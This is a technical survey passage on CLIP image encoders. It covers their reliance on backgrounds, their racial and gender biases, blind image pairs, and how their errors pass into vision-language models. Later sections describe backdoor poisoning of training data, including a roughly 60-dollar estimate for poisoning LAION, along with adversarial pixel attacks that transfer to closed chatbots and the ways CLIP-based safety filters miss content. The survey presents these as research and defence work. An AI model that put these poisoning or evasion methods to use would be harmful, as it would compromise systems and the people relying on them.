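They tested 18 models on these pictures. The last column here multiplies each model's error rate by the share of its errors that the heatmaps attribute to the background:

| Model and training data | Accuracy on new backgrounds | Background-driven, share of errors | Background-driven, share of all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 47.9% | 14.0% | 7.3% |
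| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 55.8% | 23.6% | 10.4% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 56.5% | 17.1% | 7.4% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 59.7% | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp | 62.2% | 15.7% | 5.9% |
| SigLIP 2 SO/14 | 63.3% | 25.3% | 9.3% |
| ViT-H/14 at 378 pixels, DFN-5B | 65.2% | 15.9% | 5.5% |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that carefully selected training data such as DataComp reduces background reliance. That holds for ViT-L/14, but the DataComp version of ViT-B/32 does worse than OpenAI's, and newer models aren't consistently better. Shrinking the object had a larger and more consistent effect, raising the background's share of errors to 28–51% in all 18 models.

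### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

In other tests CLIP had seemed unusually robust. Radford and colleagues compared their best CLIP model with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet that had the same accuracy there, and tested both on variants of the dataset:

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs, same procedure) | 64.3% | 70.1% |
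| ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions) | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ObjectNet (household objects in unusual positions) | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-A (pictures chosen to be hard) | 2.7% | 77.1% |

ImageNet-A consists of pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so that row favours CLIP for the same reason that CounterAnimal disfavours it. CLIP still has a large advantage in the other rows.

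CLIP differed from the ResNet in its loss, its use of language, its prompts and its data, any of which could explain its greater robustness. Fang and colleagues tested these explanations separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022). They collected the original Flickr text for some 464,000 ImageNet photographs so they could train on the same pictures with either captions or labels. Captions added little or no robustness. They concluded that CLIP was more robust mainly because its training images were more varied.

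One version of this explanation is that CLIP had seen near-copies of the test pictures in training. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) by removing the images most similar to the test sets from a LAION collection and retraining. The model kept most of its accuracy. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), they trained only on natural photographs, excluding drawings and other renditions, and accuracy on renditions fell sharply. CLIP benefits a great deal from having seen sketches, though it doesn't need to have seen a particular sketch of a dog.

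This fits the CounterAnimal results. The web has many captioned drawings, so CLIP learns to match drawings and photographs to the same words. The web has far fewer pictures of polar bears on grass, so CLIP gets less training on them.

Udandarao and colleagues took the argument from styles to individual concepts in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024). They counted how often about 4,000 concepts appeared in both the image and the caption of pairs in five training collections, and compared the counts with the zero-shot accuracy of models trained on them. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of frequency:

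$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\log_{10}(\text{frequency})$$

If going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a concept adds 10 points, the next 10 points require 90,000 more examples, and the 10 after that require 900,000 more. A model that classifies a concept "zero-shot" may therefore have seen many examples of it in training.

Rare things may also be harder to recognise or have fewer good photographs, so frequency could be a proxy for something else. Udandarao and colleagues found that the trend persisted when they controlled for the similarity of training and test pictures, and in synthetic data where they set the concept frequencies themselves. Accuracy also depends on what a category is called. In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024), Parashar and colleagues improved accuracy by replacing category names with their most common synonyms, such as "ATM" for "cash machine". The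 pictures and the image encoder were the same, so part of the frequency effect comes from the text vector. Individual concepts also vary considerably around the log-linear trend, which doesn't show how a model will do on a familiar object with an unfamiliar background.

### The 2021 audit of faces

The training data also determine which words CLIP associates with which people. Radford and colleagues audited this in their original paper with 10,000 pictures from FairFace, a collection of faces balanced across seven racial categories. They gave CLIP 21 classes. Fourteen combined a FairFace racial category with a gender, four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"), and three were related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). They designed the audit so that any answer from the last two groups was an error.

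| FairFace category | Crime-related class | Non-human class |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

CLIP assigned non-human classes to Black people almost twice as often as to any other group. It assigned crime-related classes to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women.

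Children and teenagers received these labels especially often. Radford and colleagues then added one class, "child", to the list and measured the combined rate of crime-related and non-human answers again:

| Age | Original list | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 30.3% | 2.3% |
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

The image vectors were the same in both runs, but the original list had no good option for a toddler, so "thief" or "animal" could score highest. Whoever writes the class list therefore influences how much harm the model does. The audit's rates also depend on the choice of classes, so they don't measure the associations in CLIP's vectors alone. But the list was the same for all racial groups, so it can't by itself explain the differences between them.

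### Scale and filtering

Later audits examined whether larger models and more data reduce these biases. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024), Birhane and colleagues tested 14 models trained on LAION-400M or LAION-2B. Models trained on LAION-2B, the larger dataset, were less likely to assign people to non-human classes but more likely to label them criminals. The effect on the "criminal" label depended on model size. Training on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M raised its probability by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men in ViT-L models, but lowered it by 20% and 47% in ViT-B models.

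Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) compared OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP in *Data Matters Most*. A larger encoder reduced gender bias in OpenAI's models but increased both gender and racial bias in OpenCLIP. Increasing the LAION training data from 400 million to 2 billion pairs increased OpenCLIP's bias further. At the same model size and amount of data, training on LAION produced less gender bias but more racial bias than training on OpenAI's private data, a difference that a single fairness ranking would hide.

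The broadest comparison is *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance in Vision-Language Encoders* (2025), in which Ghate and colleagues examined 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. They used embedding association tests, which measure whether two groups of items differ in their similarity to two sets of attributes. With *X* and *Y* as pictures of women and men, say, and *A* and *B* as words about family and career, the test computes for every picture *w*

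$$s(w)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

and then the effect size

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y)}{\operatorname{sd}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w)}$$

If the averages are 0.010 for women and 0.004 for men, and the standard deviation is 0.008, the effect size is 0.75.

The training dataset predicted these scores far better than the architecture did. Datasets filtered to improve accuracy tended to produce more bias, and accuracy and bias were often correlated. Filtering may favour pictures that fit their captions in the most conventional way, and when CLIP is the filter, it can pass on its own biases. But *d* is the difference between the average scores divided by their spread, so a better encoder with less random variation could have a larger *d* even if that difference were the same. An effect size also doesn't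 give the error rate for any particular use.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) most directly links CLIP's social bias to its training data. Girrbach and colleagues used automatic tools to mark people throughout the dataset and label their apparent gender and ethnicity. They found that crime-related content appeared disproportionately with men and with people labelled Black or Middle Eastern. In a linear fit, how often a concept appeared with each gender explained 60 to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP models. The labels came from models that make errors, but the result agrees with the concept-frequency findings in that CLIP's associations largely follow what occurs together in its data.

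### Removing a direction from frozen features

Someone who can't retrain the encoder may try to remove the unwanted attribute from its vectors. The simplest method finds a direction *b* of length one for the attribute, such as the difference between the average vectors of pictures of women and men, and subtracts each vector's component along it:

$$x'=x-(x\cdot b)\,b$$

Suppose the prompt "a photo of a nurse" has a component of 0.10 along this direction, and photographs of women average 0.15 along it and photographs of men −0.15. The direction then adds 0.015 to the similarity for a typical woman and subtracts 0.015 for a typical man. At the usual scale of 100, this difference of 0.03 multiplies the odds of "nurse" over a prompt with no component along *b* by about 20 for the woman compared with the man. Subtracting the component removes the difference.

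A classifier may still be able to recover the attribute from what remains. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues proved that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the groups have the same average vector. Subtracting the difference between the averages achieves this, but only for the population where the user measured it. Using a direction taken from two text prompts doesn't guarantee this, because that direction may not match the difference between the image averages.

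A non-linear classifier can separate two groups even when their average features are equal. For example, if half of the first group has a value of 1 on some coordinate and half has −1, while everyone in the second group has 0, both averages are 0, but squaring the coordinate separates the groups perfectly. Gonen and Goldberg showed a similar problem with word vectors in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019). After a popular method had removed the gender direction, a non-linear classifier could still separate words previously associated with men from those associated with women with about 89% accuracy. Removing whole attention heads from CLIP can also leave information about a property behind, because several heads often encode the same property.

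*Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?* (2021) deleted the coordinates of CLIP's feature vector that revealed the most about gender. Deleting more coordinates made image searches for gender-neutral queries return a more even mix of men and women, but also made them worse at finding the right pictures. Some of the lost information is useful for legitimate searches, such as "a man with a beard" or "a pregnant woman", which depend on directions that overlap with gender, just as redness may be medically relevant to classifying melanoma.

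Al Sahili and colleagues tested three debiasing methods that don't require retraining the encoder. All three reduced bias without eliminating it, and none was best in every case. One worked best on gender in the smaller OpenAI models, the other two were more reliable on race in OpenCLIP, and the ranking changed again with the size of the LAION collection. A method that worked on one version of CLIP therefore needs to be audited again on another, using the prompts and groups of people that the application will involve.

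## How errors and attacks pass into systems built on CLIP

A system built on a frozen CLIP encoder has access to a picture only through the encoder's features. If *f* is the encoder and *g* is everything that comes after it, then for any two pictures *x* and *x′*

$$f(x)=f(x')\;\Rightarrow\; g(f(x))=g(f(x'))$$

Suppose the encoder produces identical features for a photograph of a dog facing left and one of the dog facing right. A system that relies on those features will give the same answer about the dog's direction for both, and one answer will be wrong. A better language model after the encoder can't fix this. Many systems also share the same few encoders, so a picture that causes an error in one system may cause errors in others.

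However, two different real pictures almost never produce exactly the same features. Whether the rest of the system can tell them apart depends on how small a difference it can detect and whether it receives the patch tokens or only the image vector.

### Pairs of pictures that CLIP barely distinguishes

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, searched two image collections for "CLIP-blind pairs", which are pairs of images whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP ViT-L/14 but below 0.6 in DINOv2. They wrote a simple question about a visible difference in each of 150 pairs, such as whether a butterfly's wings are open or closed. These questions form the MMVP benchmark. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so guessing would score 25%.

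People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, so they got at least 91% of the pairs right. Of the models tested in late 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above chance. GPT-4V got 38.7% of the pairs right, and LLaVA-1.5 got 24.7%. GPT-4V's score hardly changed when the researchers swapped or relabelled the answer options, so the question format doesn't explain the errors.

The researchers then had GPT-4 sort the differences into nine kinds, such as orientation, counting and viewpoint, and built a second test, MMVP-VLM, for CLIP models themselves. It has 15 pairs of pictures for each kind, and the model must match the two pictures in a pair with their descriptions. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 19.3%, and the best of the ten models, a ViT-H/14 trained on more carefully filtered data, scored 39.3%. A model with five billion parameters scored 33.3%. Larger models and more data helped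 with only two kinds of difference, colour and the state of an object.

To test whether vision-language models inherit these weaknesses, Tong and colleagues correlated CLIP's accuracy on the nine kinds of difference with each model's accuracy on the same kinds:

| LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | Bard | Gemini | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.31 |

LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP use CLIP-style encoders, so the high correlations fit the idea that CLIP's errors carry over. But each coefficient was calculated from only nine points. Bard and Gemini, whose encoders Google had not described, correlated with CLIP about as strongly as InstructBLIP did. Google may have used similar encoders, or some visual details may be hard for any model. A model built on DINOv2 alone would have been a useful control.

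A similarity of 0.95 also doesn't prove that CLIP has lost the difference. For two vectors of length one,

$$\lVert x-x'\rVert^2=2-2\cos(x,x')$$

so at 0.95 they are still about 0.32 apart. A classifier that is sensitive to the right direction could separate them easily.

### The same encoder in a different system

LLaVA-1.5 keeps OpenAI's image encoder frozen, so if it can answer questions that CLIP can't, the encoder must have retained the information. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, compared CLIP with several language models that use exactly the same encoder weights. These are the percentages of pairs that each got right:

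| | CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaMA-3-V 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object left or right of another | 1.9% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| MMVP | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| MMVP-VLM | 20.7% | 49.6% | 49.6% |
| Winoground | 27.8% | 39.8% | 46.3% |

Guessing would score 25% on each. The MMVP figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because Li and colleagues turned the questions into captions, asked the model whether each caption fitted the picture, and used the probability of a "yes" as the caption's score.

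Changing the language model and its training while keeping the same encoder raised accuracy on MMVP by 14 points. So the encoder can't have been the only limit on LLaVA-1.5, though the better system still failed on half the image pairs.

Further experiments help explain the difference. When Li and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 that received only the class token, it scored 8.7% on left and right, compared with 68.9% for a matching version with all the patch tokens. Giving CLIP's text comparison access to the patch tokens and their positions raised its score from 1.9% to 22.3%, still below chance. Neither further training on LLaVA's data nor a stronger text encoder helped.

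LLaVA-1.5 can be converted into a CLIP-like model that compares one vector for the picture with one for the caption. The converted model scored 95.1% when it received the question along with the picture, and 0% when it didn't. CLIP computes its image vector before it receives any information about the task, so the same short vector has to serve every possible question. A language model can use the question to select the relevant image patches.

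Systems that use only the image vector, such as zero-shot classifiers, image search and web-data filters, are therefore more exposed to CLIP's weaknesses than vision-language models that take patch tokens. The correlation that Tong and colleagues found may partly reflect details that the encoder retained but that are hard for both kinds of system to extract.

### Whether the encoder or the language model is at fault

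Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, looked for the stage at which information disappears. They trained linear probes on the encoder's features, on the output of the connector that passes these to the language model, and on the language model's final states. On a dataset of dog breeds, they found:

| | Encoder | Connector | Language model's final states | Written answer |
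|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 91.9% | 88.7% | 25.9% | 19.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 91.0% | 86.9% | 51.3% | 49.4% |

The encoder distinguishes the breeds well, but the language model mostly fails to name them. One reason may be that only 0.17% of LLaVA's 665,000 fine-tuning examples concern dog breeds. The probes also had an advantage because the researchers trained them on labelled pictures of these breeds.

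For spatial relations, Chandhok and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion and blamed the encoder. But their probes probably missed spatial information that the language model could use, because they used the average of the encoder's features, and averaging blurs information about where each patch was. The language model's written answers were correct more often than the probes', and Li and colleagues had obtained 93% on left and right from the same kind of encoder.

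Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) give the most direct estimate in *Encoded but Unused*. They asked LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. For each wrong answer, they checked whether the model's internal patch tokens contained the right one. The patch tokens come before the question, and each token can attend only to earlier ones, so their contents don't depend on the question.

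The method passes each patch token through the language model's output layer, which ranks all the words in its vocabulary. Each patch's score is the proportion of competing words that rank below the correct one. If "red" ranks above nine of ten other colours, the score is 0.9. A small classifier combines the scores from all layers to decide whether the right attribute is present, and a second probe checks whether the model has located the object.

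By this measure, the model had the evidence but didn't use it in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because a probe can also give false alarms, Veikherman and colleagues added noise to the object and repeated the test. If *M* = 0 means that the probe finds no evidence and *M*₋ is its result on the noisy picture, the true share μ satisfies

$$\mu\;\ge\;1-\frac{P(M=0)}{P(M_-=0)}$$

with both probabilities taken over the original errors. The bound assumes that the probe raises at least as many false alarms on the noisy pictures as on ordinary ones that lack the evidence. For LLaVA, the probe found no evidence in 15.6% of errors. The published lower bound of 77.5% implies that the figure rose to about 69% with noise. For Qwen the lower bound was 61.0%.

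To test this further, the researchers made both models attend more to the object, which corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports the diagnosis, although about three-quarters of the errors that should have been correctable remained. The test covered only simple attributes of objects whose location the researchers already knew, and the result may not hold for details such as a tilted head or a missing handle.

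Other work also suggests that the language model affects how well these systems use visual information. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, weakened the exchange of information between patch tokens in three CLIP-based systems and found that the language model could largely make up for it. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that information for outlining objects builds up through the first two-thirds of the language model and then drops steeply. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) finds that vision-language models do much better on things that have names than on things that don't, even when probes find enough information about both.

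Reinforcement learning can improve how a model uses its visual features. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B to act in four simulated environments. Its answers to questions about pictures of those environments improved by up to about 11 points, while probes on the vision encoder showed no consistent change. In one environment, a probe on the encoder stayed between 66% and 69% accurate, while the accuracy of a probe in the middle of the language model rose from 81% to 92%. The picture reaches the language model only through the encoder, so the encoder's output must have contained information that its probe missed.

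Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, attribute these failures to a mismatch between image and text representations. They argue that images and text contain different information, so no linear map can fully translate between their representations, however large the models become. In one comparison, they measured how much two models disagree about the similarity of the same pairs of items. On a scale where the disagreement between two text models is 1.0, it was 1.3 between two DINOv3 vision models and 3.3 between a vision model and a text model.

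On the same measure, though, CLIP's image encoder and DINOv3 scored 10.9, even though both process images. CLIP's similarities may have a different overall level, so the measure doesn't isolate the gap between vision and language. Gideoni and colleagues also report that vision-language models built from better-aligned parts fail less often, but this is a correlation.

Much of this evidence comes from Qwen models, which have their own encoders, so not all of it applies to CLIP. The language model now seems to cause more errors than the encoder on simple attributes and fine categories. Neither one fully explains the errors on the small visual differences in MMVP.

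### What a CLIP filter keeps

CLIP also affects systems that never run it, because developers use its similarity scores to filter their training data. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Agnew et al., 2024) audited this filtering on CommonPool, the DataComp benchmark's unfiltered web collection. The audit used automatic tools and keywords to estimate which groups of people each image-text pair concerned. The filter removed pairs related to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates than other pairs.

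Some of these groups were already rare, and Hong and colleagues call the further loss "exclusion amplification". Suppose a group appears in 2% of the pairs, and the filter keeps 20% of those pairs but 30% of the rest. The group's share of the training data is then 0.4/(0.4 + 29.4), or about 1.3%. That is a third lower than its share of the original web collection, even if nobody intended to exclude it.

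The filter can also pass on CLIP's tendency to match text in a picture to the caption. In *T-MARS* (2023), Maini, Goyal and colleagues found that nearly 40% of LAION's pictures contain text that largely overlaps with the caption. CLIP can give such a pair a high score from the matching words alone, so the filter tends to keep it whatever else the picture shows. They masked the text, scored the pictures again and dropped those that no longer matched their captions. At one scale of the DataComp benchmark, training on the remaining data improved ImageNet accuracy by 6.5 points over the previous best method.

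Filtering by CLIP score can't favour accurate captions when the scores don't distinguish them from inaccurate ones. If CLIP scores "the mug is left of the plate" and "the mug is right of the plate" about equally for the same image, pairs with the wrong caption will pass the filter about as often as pairs with the right one. Models trained on the filtered data then learn left and right from unreliable captions. This follows from how CLIP scores such captions, but the audits of filtered data didn't test it.

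### Thresholds in safety classifiers

Some safety classifiers, like Stable Diffusion's, block a picture if the similarity between its image vector and the stored vector of any unwanted concept exceeds a threshold. Others are small models trained on image vectors, with a threshold applied to their output. In both designs, the scores of harmless and unwanted pictures usually overlap, so any threshold will usually block some harmless pictures or let some unwanted ones through. Suppose that harmless pictures score between 0.15 and 0.24 for some concept and unwanted ones between 0.21 and 0.30. A threshold of 0.21 catches nearly all the unwanted pictures but also blocks some medical illustrations or paintings, while a threshold of 0.24 lets some unwanted pictures through.

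The image vector summarises the whole picture, so a small detail may hardly change the score. The system can also miss content if nobody stored a concept for it. In their audit, Hong and colleagues found that DataComp's filter for sexually explicit images, a classifier on CLIP features, had missed some of this content.

A high similarity score between an image and a concept doesn't guarantee that the image contains the concept. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) shows that images with almost no recognisable content can match a chosen target in OpenCLIP's vector space. The same happened with DINOv3, which isn't trained on captions, so captions aren't the cause. Similarity is often a useful guide to the content of natural photographs, but it can fail on images unlike those the encoder was trained on. A safety system that may receive such images needs a second check that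 doesn't depend on the same vector.

### Poisoned training pairs

CLIP learns from web pages that anyone can edit, so an attacker may be able to insert image-text pairs into its training data. This can create a backdoor, which means the model behaves normally until a picture contains a trigger, such as a small patch, and then gives an answer the attacker chose. Researchers measure both accuracy on ordinary pictures and the attack success rate, which is the share of pictures with the trigger that get the attacker's answer. A successful backdoor barely changes accuracy on ordinary pictures, so a standard benchmark won't reveal it.

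In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) created a working backdoor with 300 poisoned image-caption pairs in a dataset of three million (0.01%). They needed as few as three pairs to make the model misclassify one particular picture. The contrastive loss plausibly explains why so few pairs can create a backdoor. If a patch appears only with captions about one subject, it is an unusually reliable clue to the caption, and training rewards the model for using it.

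*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) estimated that an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million image-text pairs, for about 60 dollars. The collection is a list of links, and the content behind a link can change after someone has checked it. Storing a digital fingerprint of each picture lets later users detect such changes, although this check also excludes pictures that changed for harmless reasons.

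A backdoor in the encoder can pass to any system that uses its features. A classifier trained on clean images may still inherit the backdoor, because the trigger alters the features before they reach the classifier.

One repair is to fine-tune the encoder on clean data. *CleanCLIP* (Bansal and colleagues, 2023) combines the usual contrastive loss with separate objectives for images and for text, which weaken the link between the trigger and the target captions. This made several known backdoor attacks much less effective while preserving accuracy on ordinary pictures. But *BadCLIP* (Liang and colleagues, 2023) then introduced an attack that remained effective after such repairs. A user who doesn't know the trigger also can't measure whether a repair has worked.

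One way to detect backdoors is to search the training data for poisoned samples. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), Huang, Erfani and colleagues found that these samples have unusually sparse neighbourhoods in CLIP's vector space, so standard outlier detection methods could find them. Cleaning three million image-text pairs took about 15 minutes on four GPUs. The researchers also found an unintentional backdoor in CC3M, a widely used dataset, and found that a popular OpenCLIP model had learned it.

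*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng and colleagues, 2023) proposes DECREE, a method for users who have the encoder but not its training data. It searches for a small pattern that makes the encoder give many different pictures nearly the same vector. An ordinary encoder should need a large pattern for that, while a backdoored one needs only a small pattern. Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on more than 400 encoders with planted backdoors, including versions of CLIP. An attack without a compact trigger could be harder to detect this way.

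### Small changes to pixels

An attacker who can't influence training may instead alter a picture by amounts too small for people to notice. These changes can add up because a 224×224 colour image contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose a similarity score changes at a rate of 0.0001 per unit for each number, and the attacker shifts every number by 2/255 in the most harmful direction. If the effects simply add, the score moves by about 0.12, while the correct prompt often leads by only a few hundredths.

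Such changes can transfer between systems. If two chatbots share a frozen encoder, a picture that produces the wrong features in one produces the same wrong features in the other. The changes can also transfer when the encoders differ. In *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (2023), Dong and colleagues altered pictures using open models and tested them on closed ones. The pictures caused wrong descriptions 22% of the time in Bard, 26% in Bing Chat and 86% in ERNIE Bot. Those systems are now old, but the results show that keeping a model's weights secret doesn't make it safe from such attacks.

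The main defence is adversarial fine-tuning, which trains the image encoder on altered pictures. TeCoA, the first such method for CLIP, trains it to match each altered picture with the prompt for its correct label. FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in *Robust CLIP* (2024), needs no labels. It minimises

$$\mathbb E_x\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\lVert f_\theta(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\rVert_2^2$$

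where *f*₀ is the original encoder, *f*<sub>θ</sub> the new one, and ε the largest change allowed to any pixel value. The new encoder learns to map even the worst altered version of a picture to the features that the original encoder gave the unaltered one. Its features for ordinary pictures also stay close to the old ones, so the rest of the system still works.

Schlarmann and colleagues could therefore put the new encoder into existing vision-language models without retraining them. With a more strongly protected version of the encoder, LLaVA lost about a tenth of its captioning score on ordinary pictures. Under attack, it kept at least a third of the original score, while with the unprotected encoder its score fell almost to zero. The protection holds only for changes of about the size used in training and doesn't address visible changes such as added words.

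An encoder's robustness also depends on the attacks used to train it. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) altered pictures of six kinds of animal to lower their similarity to the template "A photo of a" followed by the animal's name. That similarity fell every time, but similarity to richer descriptions fell in only 64.8% of cases, and in only 28.6% when they also compared separate crops of each picture with the descriptions.

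An attacker could target better prompts too, so they are not a defence in themselves. The result suggests that training on a single template prepares the encoder for too narrow an attack. SAFT, the Melbourne team's alternative, trains the encoder on pictures altered to reduce their average similarity to several descriptions. On 15 datasets not used in training, its average accuracy under attack was at least 3.85 points higher than that of earlier methods, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures was the second highest.

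*Robust-LLaVA* (2025) takes an approach that requires more training. It replaces CLIP with encoders that were adversarially trained at large scale from the start, then trains the language model to use them. The paper reports that robustness doubled on average in captioning and rose by half in question answering. The new encoders aren't drop-in replacements, because the old connector doesn't fit their features.

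### Testing, retraining or editing

Testing from the outside has revealed most of the failures that matter to users, including the MMVP errors, the mislabelling of faces and the effects of unusual backgrounds. It works on closed models and measures the whole system, including any compensation by the language model. But testers have to think of the right test, which is hard when they don't know the trigger or spurious cue.

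Good scores can also be misleading. Lan (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, removed a substantial fraction of the image tokens from several vision-language models and found that their scores on a widely used hallucination test barely fell. A useful check is to degrade or hide the visual evidence and see whether the score drops.

Replacing or retraining the encoder can help even when nobody knows the internal cause of a failure. Tong and colleagues tried supplying LLaVA-1.5 with patch tokens from both CLIP and DINOv2:

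| Encoder | Image tokens | MMVP | Questions about text | MMBench (general questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 336 pixels | 576 | 24.7% | 61.3% | 67.7% |
| CLIP and DINOv2, 224 pixels | 512 | 28.0% | 55.3% | 61.6% |
| CLIP and DINOv2, 336 pixels | 1,152 | 31.3% | 58.7% | 65.4% |

The larger combination got ten more MMVP pairs right but needed twice as many tokens and was worse at reading text. Li and colleagues gained a similar amount, about 6 points, by changing only LLaVA-1.5's decoding method, so part of the gain did not require a second encoder.

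Retraining CLIP to capture more detail has had modest results so far. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) made the similarities between CLIP's image vectors more like DINOv2's. This improved three CLIP models by 2.2 to 3.0 points on MMVP-VLM, which is three or four of the test's 135 pairs. *un²CLIP* (2025), which retrains the encoder using a model that generates pictures from CLIP vectors, reports the best average among several such methods.

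Some models, such as Gemma 4 and Fuyu, pass image patches to the language model without a separate vision encoder, so they can't inherit CLIP's errors through its features. However, *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026) reports that someone with access to these models' image tokens could recover short written text from 21 or 22 of 24 pictures. The same method recovered none from three models with encoders, so an encoder that discards detail can protect privacy as well as cause errors.

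Inspecting and editing components has worked best when researchers already knew the failure and could produce examples of it. Removing a few attention heads reduced typographic attacks, deleting channels repaired the classifier misled by a logo, and attribution showed that a melanoma classifier relied on redness. These edits take less compute than retraining, but they require access to the weights and can remove abilities that users need, such as reading. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) switches off sparse features in CLIP's layer 18 to find out why a vision-language model answers MMVP questions incorrectly. In one case, this took two rounds of removing features related to sitting. Such case studies can explain individual errors, but they don't show how often an edit would help.

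Backdoors are a harder test because the user may not know that anything is wrong. *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* (He et al., 2025) splits the image vectors of pictures containing a backdoor trigger into contributions from attention heads and MLPs. Patch triggers mainly affected heads in the last layer, while triggers spread across the whole picture mainly affected MLPs in several late layers. Repairing the affected heads' outputs weakened the attacks. But the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so they knew which pictures to examine.

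No one seems to have publicly reported finding an unknown, deliberately planted backdoor in a released CLIP model by examining its components alone. The closest case is the unintentional backdoor in CC3M, which Huang and colleagues found from the arrangement of vectors without knowing the trigger. Their method needs the training pairs, so users can't apply it to OpenAI's original model, whose training data remain private. DECREE doesn't need the training pairs, but it detects a backdoor by trying out patterns on the encoder and doesn't examine its heads or neurons.
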